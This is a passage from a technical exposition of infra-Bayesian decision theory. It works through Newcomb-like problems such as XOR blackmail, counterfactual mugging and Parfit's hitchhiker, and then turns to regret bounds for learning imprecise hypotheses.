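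Kosoy disagreed that the theory treats the environment as a black box. The structure of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis reflects the structure of the problem it describes, so she expected that the experience needed to learn it would grow with the problem's intrinsic complexity. An agent that found good behaviour purely by trial and error would need much more experience.

Filan accepted that the theory involves more than sampling, but he still thought its failure on transparent Newcomb's problem was revealing. Without changes he found somewhat hacky, the agent looks for acts that do well across its probability distributions rather than working out what logically causes a program like itself to succeed. Kosoy granted some truth in this, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and cannot be a "god-given system of logical relationships". Appel replied that the 2020 account had not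 held up well and that a fuller treatment of pseudocausal and acausal belief functions was coming.

The revised account answers part of the criticism. Acausal belief functions represent the full-box problem without surmeasures, and an agent with the right one gets the $100. But the belief function only records that the box is full for some policies and empty for others. It doesn't include an explanation, such as the predictor running a copy of the agent's reasoning. Functional decision theory starts from that connection, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a general method for working out which facts depend on the agent's decision. Filan's objection therefore still applies to how an agent would arrive at the right acausal belief function.

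## XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and transparent boxes worked through

In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb uses contradictions in place of Nirvana to treat the other standard problems about predictors, and states every result as a loss between 0 and 1. In this form, the problems are small enough to calculate by hand, and the results can be compared with the choices that follow from causal and evidential decision theory.

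### Contributions and missing mass

A contribution gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to at most 1. Any shortfall is the probability of a contradiction, as in the opaque Newcomb's problem. The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's loss times its weight, as for a probability distribution. If a contribution gives weight 0.5 to an outcome with loss 0.4 and weight 0.3 to an outcome with loss 1, its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. The weights sum to 0.8, and the shortfall of 0.2 adds no loss.

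A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome weight 0. It is also downward-closed, meaning that lowering the weights of any member gives another member. The expected loss of a supracontribution Θ is

E_Θ[L] = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x)L(x).

Murphy now picks the member with the highest expected loss. Lowering a weight never raises the expected loss, so downward closure doesn't change this maximum, just as upper-completeness doesn't change the minimum for inframeasures. Adding every contribution below the members of a credal set therefore turns it into a supracontribution without changing any of its expected losses.

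A distribution can belong to a supracontribution to a degree, which is why Gelb calls the theory fuzzy. The degree is the largest number p for which the set contains p times the distribution. For example, in the set built from a fair coin and a contribution that gives heads weight 0.6 and tails weight 0, the fair coin has degree 1 and a coin that always lands heads has degree 0.6.

Contributions are a special case of a-measures. If reward is 1 minus loss, a contribution with total weight w gives the same values as an a-measure with the same weights and an offset of 1 − w. Missing mass therefore counts as a reward of 1, as finite Nirvana does, and has the same weakness when a false prediction seldom leads to a contradiction.

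### A state that contains the prediction

Gelb's model, the supra-POMDP, extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in which the world has a hidden state that changes with the agent's acts. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. In a supra-POMDP, supracontributions replace the probability distributions over the first state and over each next state. Murphy picks one contribution from the relevant set each time.

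The model starts with a function ν that gives the probabilities of the next observation for each policy and each sequence of observations so far. Each state of the model consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far. One episode, or run of the problem, goes as follows.

1. Murphy chooses the predicted policy. Every policy is available, and there are no observations yet.
2. The agent acts. If the predicted policy prescribes the same act, the next observation has the probabilities that ν gives for the predicted policy. The new state adds this observation to the record and keeps the prediction.
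3. If the predicted policy prescribes a different act, the only available contribution is zero. The history ends in a contradiction and loses all its weight.
4. After the last step, the model returns to the start, and Murphy may choose a new prediction.

The agent never sees the prediction. Murphy's choices can depend on everything that has happened, including in earlier episodes, but within an episode the prediction is Murphy's only real choice.

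The number of states grows very quickly. A problem with two acts and two possible observations at each of ten steps already has 2^1,023 policies. The construction is therefore a way to state small problems exactly, but nobody could use it unchanged for large ones.

### XOR blackmail

The name of this problem comes from "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the version that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest blackmailer knows whether the rumour is true and can predict the homeowner. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

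- There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. Gelb assumes a perfect predictor and a 1% probability of termites. The loss is the cost divided by $1,000,000.

| Policy | No termites (probability 0.99) | Termites (probability 0.01) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
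| Pay | Letter arrives, loss 0.001 | No letter, loss 1 | 0.00099 + 0.01 = 0.01099 |
| Refuse | No letter, loss 0 | Letter arrives, loss 1 | 0.01 |

Refusing is better by 0.00099, or $990 on average. In the supra-POMDP, Murphy can also make false predictions.

| Agent's policy | Prediction: pay | Prediction: refuse | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

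Suppose the agent's policy is to pay but Murphy predicts that it will refuse. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, so the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 there are termites and a letter arrives. The agent then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this branch loses its weight of 0.01. The termite damage therefore drops out of the sum and the expected loss is 0, so Murphy does better with the correct prediction.

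If the agent refuses but Murphy predicts that it will pay, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 and the agent contradicts the prediction. That leaves only the branch with termites and no letter, which has a weight of 0.01 and a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.01, the same as under a correct prediction. The agent refuses, and its calculated loss equals its true loss.

The remaining weights must not be rescaled to sum to 1, because the branch that survives when Murphy falsely predicts payment would then have probability 1. Refusing would have a loss of 1, and the agent would pay.

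An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter makes much the same calculation as the rescaled one. If they pay, there are no termites and they lose $1,000; if they refuse, there are termites and they lose $1,000,000. So they pay, and the blackmailer can collect from them in 99% of cases. Causal decision theorists refuse, because paying costs $1,000 and doesn't affect whether there are termites.

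*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gave an earlier version with higher stakes. A trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends a similar message asking for $100 million. The evidential program pays whenever the message arrives. Its average loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a program that refuses. The philosopher Ellery Eells had argued that evidential agents with enough self-knowledge usually avoid such mistakes, but Soares and Fallenstein designed the case so that this defence doesn't apply.

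Blackmail of this kind is better evidence against evidential theory than Newcomb's problem. David Lewis charged in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", favouring acts for the good news they bring rather than for what they achieve. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree but point out that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish the charge, since other theories, including functional decision theory, also recommend taking only one box.

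Causal theorists are vulnerable to a different blackmailer. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a virus that will cost the trading program at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she predicts that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a causal program pays, which makes it a target. In Gelb's model, a program that pays loses $100 million when Murphy predicts payment. The infra-Bayesian program refuses because refusing loses nothing: if the prediction is correct, the researcher doesn't release the virus, and if it is false, the result is a contradiction.

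### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing.

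Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to winning $10,000 and a loss of 1 to paying $100. If no money changes hands, the loss is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Prediction: pay | Prediction: refuse | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

When the prediction is false, the branch after tails ends in a contradiction, so only the branch after heads remains. Murphy chooses the correct prediction for both policies, and the agent pays.

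The small margin between 0.5 and 0.495 depends on the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for money with probability 0.1 and otherwise considers whether to give the agent the prize. If the predictor is correct, paying is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $8,990. If Murphy falsely predicts refusal, an agent that pays gets nothing with probability 0.9, and the contradiction with probability 0.1 counts as $10,000, for a total of $1,000. The agent still pays, because refusing is worth $0, but it undervalues its policy by almost $8,000.

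Causal and evidential theorists refuse to pay once they have seen tails, because the coin has already landed and paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of it. Both would commit to paying if they could do so before the toss. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party that costs you $1,000 if you refuse, but rules it out because you learn of the game only after the toss.

The infra-Bayesian agent needs no contract because it evaluates the whole policy under ν, in which heads and tails each have probability ½. The argument for paying works only if the agent's beliefs before the toss gave the game some weight. If it formed its first beliefs after seeing tails, and they contained no branch with heads, it would have no reason to pay.

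A reader of Nesov's essay objected that there could just as easily be a second predictor, Nomega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would refuse the first one. Another reader calculated when paying is the better policy. Let p be the probability of meeting Nomega rather than the first predictor. With Nesov's amounts, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay if p is below 99/299, or about 33%. Gelb's model leads to the same decision for every p below 1. But if Nomega is certain to appear, nobody asks the agent for money, and nothing can expose a false prediction that it would pay. The model gives both policies a value of $0, although refusing would earn $10,000. Pseudocausality fails here, as it does in the full-box problem.

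### When the empty box matters

Gelb also considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box always holds $1,000. A perfect predictor leaves the other box empty if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

| Agent's policy | Prediction: always one-box | Prediction: one-box if empty, two-box if full | Prediction: two-box if empty, one-box if full | Prediction: always two-box | Worst |
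|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if empty, two-box if full | Contradiction | $1,001,000 | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box if empty, one-box if full | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always two-box | Contradiction | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

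The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. An agent with this policy would get nothing if the box were empty, but the predictor can't leave it empty without being wrong. The agent therefore finds the box full and takes $1,001,000.

In the last two rows, some false predictions lead to no contradiction. For example, Murphy could fill the box without contradiction for an agent that would two-box on seeing it empty. But these mistakes would benefit the agent, so Murphy doesn't make them. In the full-box problem, the undetectable mistakes harm the agent, and Gelb's model gives the wrong answer.

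A causal theorist who sees an empty box takes both boxes, since $1,000 is better than nothing, and also takes both if the box is full. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the causal theorist gets $1,000. If the predictor is perfect, evidential theory can't assign a value to one-boxing on seeing an empty box, because that act has probability zero. If the predictor makes rare mistakes, the act has a value of $0, so the evidential theorist also two-boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

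### Comparing the verdicts

In Gelb's comparison, evidential theory finds the best policy in the opaque Newcomb's problem but not in XOR blackmail, and causal theory does the reverse. Neither finds it in counterfactual mugging or with transparent boxes. The infra-Bayesian agent finds it in Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the empty-box problem. In the full-box problem, it fails if the predictor is perfect, but finds the best policy if the predictor makes occasional mistakes and the agent plays enough episodes.

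The best policy in this comparison is the one with the lowest expected loss under ν before the agent observes anything. But Gelb judges causal and evidential theory on the acts they recommend after the letter has arrived or the coin has landed. An evidential theorist who chose a whole policy in advance would refuse the blackmailer, pay the mugger and earn the $1,001,000. Most of the infra-Bayesian advantage over evidential theory in these examples therefore comes from choosing policies in advance. Worst-case reasoning over sets contributes little, because ν gives each policy a single distribution, which Murphy must reproduce.

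Whether success by this standard makes a theory rational is a separate dispute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in a critical review that Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A causal theorist can reply that people who find a full box and leave $1,000 behind do worse than they could have in that situation. The infra-Bayesian calculations assume an answer to this dispute, so they can't settle it.

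Gelb remarks that infra-Bayesian decision theory can be seen as an approximation to functional decision theory, which would choose the best policy in every example. An advantage of the infra-Bayesian version, Gelb adds, is that a learning agent could run it as code. The comparison is difficult to test because functional decision theory is not yet fully specified. An agent's decision function has a fixed output, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory, although they consider the difficulty technical and not philosophical. Levinstein and Soares add that the theory also needs a measure of similarity between decision procedures to handle a predictor who runs only a rough copy of the agent.

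Different ways of filling these gaps lead to different advice. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that one formulation leads two similar agents to cooperate and another doesn't. The theories in this family also disagree about counterfactual mugging. A contributor to the forum thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* explains that timeless decision theory, an older relative, updates on the coin and then ignores the branch in which the agent would have won, while updateless theory does not. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version compares policies instead of single acts, and Gelb's claim that functional theory always chooses the best policy seems to rely on that version. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing operation, which it calls a logical do-operator. This is harder to define than its causal counterpart because an agent may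 already have observed the logical effects of the act it is considering, which can't happen with causal effects.

Gelb's model avoids impossible suppositions. It assigns an expected loss to each policy and removes the weight from cases where the agent's act conflicts with the prediction, instead of describing what would happen in them. It sometimes disagrees with functional theory, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Her predictions are 99% accurate, and death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying her is equivalent to one-boxing in the full-box problem. A functional theorist pays, but causal and evidential theorists see no reason to pay once they are in the city, so the driver usually leaves them behind.

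Suppose we put this problem into Gelb's model and set the best outcome, a free ride, at a loss of 0. A contradiction then counts as $0, and the average results are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Prediction: pay | Prediction: refuse | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | −$990,000 |
| Refuse | −$10,000 | −$990,000 | −$990,000 |

Murphy predicts refusal for both policies. An agent that would pay can prove the prediction wrong only in the 1% of cases where it reaches the city anyway, and the contradiction is worth no more to it than a free ride, so in a single episode the agent is indifferent between paying and refusing. Making contradictions slightly better than any real outcome would break the tie in favour of paying, but the agent would still expect to die. An agent that used Kosoy and Appel's belief function directly would value paying at −$10,990 and refusing at −$990,000,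 so it would pay.

Gelb's remark is therefore accurate for the choices in most of these problems, but less accurate for a single encounter in which the agent probably cannot expose a false prediction.

### Smaller test problems

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that reasons about itself can go wrong in a trivial choice between taking $5 and taking $10. Suppose it proves that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in logic because its first part is false, and an agent that relies on such statements may take the $5. Soares and Fallenstein note a related problem for an evidential agent that is certain it will take the $5, since it can't condition on taking the $10, which has probability zero. A belief function has a set of measures for every policy, including those the agent will not follow. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore values taking the $10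 at $10 and taking the $5 at $5, and it takes the $10.

In the troll bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. Kosoy and Appel consider a version in which the agent knows which act it intends, but a random device occasionally reverses the act, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses by accident. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, an explosion is worth 0, and the device reverses 1% of acts. Intending to cross is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, and intending to stay is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so the agent crosses. As in the cosmic ray problem, an evidential agent that was almost certain it intended to stay might never try to cross.

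In Levinstein and Soares's version of the Death in Damascus problem, fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1 and surviving is worth $1,000. In one account of causal decision theory, the agent deliberates until it gives probability 0.5005 to staying and 0.4995 to fleeing, when both options look equally good. It may then pay $1 to flee and die in Aleppo. Because Death is waiting in both cases, the infra-Bayesian agent values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, so it stays.

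In another variant, travel to Aleppo is free and the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 after the cost of the climb, because the agent gets to talk to the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever causal theorists think Death might be, they calculate that one of the two cities is at least as good as Olympus, so they never climb, and they die in a city, which is worth $0. The infra-Bayesian agent compares $500 on Olympus with $0 in either city and climbs, as functional and evidential theorists do.

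The absent-minded driver problem doesn't fit a theory whose agents remember their whole history. In the usual version, turning off at the first junction is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who remembers the first junction turns off at the second and gets 4. The forgetful driver must use the same rule at both. If he drives on with probability c at each junction, his expected reward is 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c², which is highest at c = ⅔, where it is 4/3. An infra-Bayesian policy can treat the two junctions differently, so it solves an easier problem. Requiring it to act the same way at both would not be enough, because the best rule is random and Kosoy and Appel's policies are deterministic.

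### The model is given in advance

All these results share the main limit of the maximin UDT theorem, which is that the agent starts with the correct model of the problem. Once the model specifies how the observations depend on each policy, finding the best policy is only arithmetic, and most of the philosophical disagreement is about which ν to choose.

XOR blackmail shows how much depends on that choice. Gelb's ν gives termites a probability of 1% whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse. This expresses the judgement that paying has no influence on termites, which is the objection causal and functional theorists make to the evidential view. The formalism also allows a ν in which termites have a probability of 1% under refusal and 0.1% under payment. With that ν, paying would have an expected loss of about 0.002, and the infra-Bayesian agent would pay.

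A case from Levinstein and Soares raises the same issue for Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A functional decision theorist with blue eyes takes both, because the prediction doesn't depend on how they decide. The correct ν leaves the opaque box empty for a blue-eyed agent whatever its policy, so the infra-Bayesian agent with this ν also takes both boxes and gets $1,000. But a predictor who read blue-eyed people's minds with 99% accuracy would have the same record with them. An agent could find out which kind of predictor it faces by playing repeatedly, taking only the opaque box in some rounds, and seeing whether the contents change.

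## Learning from repeated play, in theory and in experiments

A blue-eyed agent that meets the same predictor many times can test her. Suppose it considers two hypotheses: she reads minds with 99% accuracy, or she looks only at eye colour and always leaves the opaque box empty for blue-eyed people. The agent takes only the opaque box for k rounds. If the million ever appears, the agent knows that she reads minds, so it keeps taking only the opaque box. If the million doesn't appear, the agent takes both boxes from then on.

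If the predictor looks at eye colour, the k test rounds cost the agent $1,000 each, an average of 1,000k/n dollars a round over n rounds. If she reads minds, the tests cost nothing, but with probability 0.01^k she errs in all of them and the agent wrongly gives up, which costs it $979,000 in every later round. With k = 4 and n = 10,000, the average cost is $0.40 a round in the first case and about one cent in the second. If the agent lengthens the test slowly as n grows, both averages shrink towards zero.

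### Regret on an imprecise hypothesis

The regret of a policy on a hypothesis is what the agent loses by not knowing from the start that the hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Appel define it for a belief function Θ as

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π* of V_Θ(π*) − V_Θ(π),

where V_Θ(π) is the worst expected utility of π over the set Θ(π). For an ordinary environment, this is the usual regret of reinforcement learning.

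The utility function depends on the agent's patience. If r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, then

U_γ = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The policies cannot depend on which hypothesis is true. An agent with γ close to 1 can spend a long time on tests, because they take up a small share of its future.

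Not every class of hypotheses is learnable. Suppose that under one hypothesis, a bird that starts on Lever 1 gets seeds forever and a bird that starts on Lever 2 breaks the machine for good. Under another hypothesis, the levers' effects are swapped. Whichever lever the bird tries first, its regret is 1 under one of the hypotheses, however patient it is. A class is therefore learnable only if the agent can avoid such traps while it is still finding out where they are.

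With an imprecise hypothesis, the agent compares its results with the best guarantee, not the best result it could have had. Suppose Lever 2 always gives seeds with probability 0.4. Lever 1's chance of seeds may change from one try to the next, but it never falls below 0.6 under a generous hypothesis, or below 0.2 under a stingy one. The best guarantee is 0.6 if the generous hypothesis holds and 0.4 if only the stingy one does.

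The bird can start on Lever 1 and stay there as long as the lever's results are consistent with a reward chance of at least 0.6. If only the stingy hypothesis holds, Murphy can mislead the bird only by letting Lever 1 yield rewards at a rate of about 0.6 or more, which is better than the 0.4 the bird could have secured. If the rate falls noticeably below 0.6, the bird moves to Lever 2.

If Lever 1 gives seeds 90% of the time, both hypotheses are true. Appel explained to a reader that an agent which learns a class of hypotheses will, in the limit of patience, do at least as well as every true hypothesis in the class guarantees. Here that means an average of at least 0.6. The agent can get this guarantee without a hypothesis that describes the environment completely, but it would need one to be assured of 0.9.

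### Optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

If a class of hypotheses is learnable, an infra-Bayesian agent can learn it by optimizing for a prior that gives every hypothesis in the class a positive probability, without a special learning procedure. Kosoy and Appel prove that any family of policies that is optimal for such a prior learns the class.

The proof is short. Let ζᵢ be the prior probability of hypothesis i. The value of a policy under the prior is the average of its values on the hypotheses, so the optimal policy also has the lowest average regret. If some other family of policies has regret that tends to zero on every hypothesis, its average regret tends to zero, and so does that of the optimal family. Regret is never negative, so

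regret on hypothesis i ≤ (average regret) / ζᵢ.

As the average regret shrinks, the regret on each hypothesis must also shrink. For example, if a hypothesis has prior probability 0.01 and the average regret is 0.001, the regret on that hypothesis is at most 0.1. The result does not establish how patient the agent must be, and the agent may need to be very patient for hypotheses it considers improbable.

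One reader found this kind of average odd, because the agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses but assumes the worst within each. Kosoy replied that the average measures how far the agent falls short of one that already knows the true hypothesis. It also allows more regret on complex hypotheses, which are harder to learn. Anyone who dislikes the prior can require low regret on every hypothesis equally, as Kosoy's papers do, or use a set of priors, which includes both approaches as special cases.

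### When the model's best policy is best in reality

Low regret on a hypothesis is useful only if the hypothesis represents the real problem well. Gelb's model of a predictor allows false predictions that never occur in reality, and in the full-box problem with a perfect predictor, these predictions lead the agent to the wrong policy. Gelb proves that repetition removes this error when the problem is pseudocausal, meaning that there is an optimal policy π* such that an agent following any suboptimal policy has some chance of acting differently from an agent following π*.

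Let ν be the real problem, which the agent plays again and again, and let M be Gelb's model of it, in which Murphy chooses a new prediction for each episode. If ν is pseudocausal, then

|lowest expected loss in M − lowest expected loss in ν| → 0 as γ → 1.

Any family of policies whose loss in M approaches the lowest possible also becomes optimal in ν.

The proof bounds the model's lowest loss from both sides. Murphy can always predict correctly, so a policy's loss in the model is never below its real loss. The model's lowest loss is therefore at least L*, the lowest real loss.

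For the other side, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. If Murphy's prediction has no chance of leading to a contradiction, π* could have produced everything that happens under the predicted policy. By pseudocausality, the predicted policy is then optimal too, and the loss is at most L*. So any prediction that raises the loss above L* has some chance of leading to a contradiction. Murphy has finitely many relevant choices, so there is a number α below 1 such that each such prediction leaves at most a fraction α of the weight.

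If Murphy makes m harmful predictions, the remaining weight is at most α^m, and so is the total discounted loss. The loss is also at most 1 − γ^m + γ^m L*, because the predictions do the most damage if they all come at the start and each causes a loss of 1. The first bound is close to zero when m is large, and the second is close to L* when m is small compared with the agent's patience. So as γ approaches 1, no choice of m lets Murphy keep the loss above L*.

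### The noisy full-box problem over many episodes

Gelb illustrates this with a version of the full-box problem that has two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor always fills the second box for agents who would take only that box on seeing it full. For all other agents, she fills it by mistake with probability ε. The loss is 0 for leaving with $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and about 0.999 for $1,000.

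An agent that always takes both boxes finds the large box empty with probability 1 − ε, so its average loss is 0.999(1 − ε) however many episodes it plays. An agent that takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty has an actual loss of 0.001. But if Murphy predicts in every episode that this agent always takes both boxes, the agent's history avoids a contradiction only if the large box is empty every time. Under these predictions, its average loss over n episodes is 0.999(1 − ε)^n.

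With n = 1, the two losses are equal. As in Parfit's hitchhiker, a contradiction in a single episode is worth no more than the best real outcome, which here is the $1,001,000 that a two-boxer gets when the predictor fills the box by mistake.

Repetition breaks the tie because a contradiction in any episode removes the whole history, including the losses from earlier episodes. Murphy's best response is then to make some false predictions and some correct ones. With m false predictions, the average loss is

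(1 − ε)^m × (0.999m + 0.001(n − m)) / n.

The table gives the results for ε = 0.01.

| Episodes | Always two-box | One-box if full, all predictions false | One-box if full, Murphy's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.00004 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | almost 0 | 0.004 |
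| 100,000 | 0.989 | almost 0 | 0.001 |

With two episodes, one-boxing on a full box is already the better of these policies, though only by 0.01. The model's estimate of its value becomes correct only in much longer runs. In a run of 1,000 episodes, Murphy's best strategy is to make about 99 false predictions, and Murphy stops gaining from false predictions only when a run has about 99,000 episodes or more. An agent choosing between this game and another opportunity could therefore turn down a game worth nearly $1,000,000 a round, even though it would play the game well if it had to.

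If the predictor is perfect, ε is 0 and repetition has no effect. In the model, every policy has a loss of at least 0.999, and an agent can take both boxes forever with zero regret. Gelb notes that such an agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

If M belongs to a learnable class, the result about optimal policies implies that an agent that is optimal for a prior over the class comes to have low regret on M. Gelb's theorem then implies that the agent does nearly as well as possible in ν. Neither result shows which classes are learnable or how long learning takes.

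### How fast an agent can learn

In a 2024 master's thesis, Kosoy answered both questions for a class of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an arm and sees an outcome. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In every round, nature may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The regret over N rounds is N times the best guarantee, minus the lowest expected total reward that nature can force on the agent.

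The thesis gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips is constant, but residents divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and the split may depend on the lights. Standard bandit theory assumes either that each arm has a fixed average reward or that the reward varies regularly from arm to arm, and neither assumption holds here. The city can still learn the constants, such as the expected number of trips, and choose the timing with the best guarantee.

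The theorem needs assumptions about the credal sets, the rewards and how the hypotheses are related:

- Each credal set consists of all distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. In the traffic example, one equation fixes the expected total of beach and cinema trips.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and small changes in the outcome change it only a little.
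- The coefficients of the equations depend linearly on a list of unknown parameters, and there are finitely many of these.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses. It picks the one with the highest guarantee and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome narrows the set substantially, then picks again. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about what nature will do within it. If the chosen hypothesis is wrong, the agent either earns about as much as that hypothesis guaranteed or gets evidence against it.

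Kosoy proves that the algorithm's expected regret is at most of the order

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C,

leaving out logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the parameter space, D_W is the number of independent equations, and C is the range of possible rewards. R measures the size of the parameter vector, and S is the sine of an angle between the equations' solutions and the edge of the outcome space. The regret per round therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√N, again up to logarithms, and the number of arms doesn't matter.

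Total regret grows only with the logarithm of N if the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap. Such a gap exists if, under each hypothesis, the worst case for the best arm is better by a fixed margin than the best case for any arm with a lower guarantee.

The restriction to equations affects how fast regret can grow. Kosoy constructs a family of problems whose credal sets approach ones defined by inequalities, such as "the expected value is at least this much". In D dimensions, regret on these problems can grow as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), which is N^0.9 for D = 21. So no single √N bound can hold for all dimensions if S may become arbitrarily small.

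In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) dropped the linear structure and asked which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at all. As before, a model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each decision a, and nature picks a distribution from that set in every round.

Their central quantity is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of difficulty from earlier work on ordinary models. Suppose an agent has an estimate of how outcomes depend on its decisions, assigns probabilities to its possible next decisions, and picks one at random. Some models agree so closely with the estimate on those decisions that the agent could hardly distinguish them from it by observing the outcomes. The agent must therefore choose probabilities that give it low regret under all these models. The coefficient dec(ε) is roughly the regret it cannot avoid when "closely"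 means within a distance ε. A set-valued model agrees with the estimate if the estimated distribution lies in or near the model's set.

Appel and Kosoy prove that, over T rounds, an algorithm has regret of at most

2T × dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

Here β limits the total error of the agent's estimates and α limits how far they overstate its rewards, and both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent needs both because an estimate can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. Suppose a true model guarantees only that an arm's mean reward is at least 0.7. If the mean is actually 0.8 and the agent keeps estimating 0.9, its estimate is consistent with the model in every round but always 0.1 too high.

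To produce good estimates, the algorithm simulates a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who makes money whenever the model is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor makes money whenever the market overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than that total, so the market's errors must be small in total. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the total squared error is at most ln(200,000), or about 12.2, however many rounds the agent plays.

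This nearly settles which classes are learnable, if learnable means that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. The agent can learn a class if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow slowly enough. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

Appel and Kosoy also improve the regret bounds for two settings. In Kosoy's linear bandits, the bound is now proportional to D_Z instead of its square. The other setting is a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state and nature picks the distribution of the next state and reward from a set that depends on the current state and action. With episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, the bound over T episodes is of the order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For 10 steps,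 5 states and 2 actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound on average regret per episode is about 158/√T, which falls below 0.1 after about 2.5 million episodes.

These are bounds on experience, not computing time. Kosoy's thesis does not address its algorithm's computing time, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for Markov decision processes is not efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could also achieve regret that grows as √T.

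### Whether the bounds apply to predictors

The general bounds can apply to problems with a predictor if each decision is a whole policy for one episode. Appel and Kosoy treat episodes of many steps as single decisions in this way. A model may assign any credal set to any decision, so the outcome can depend on what the policy would do in situations that never arise.

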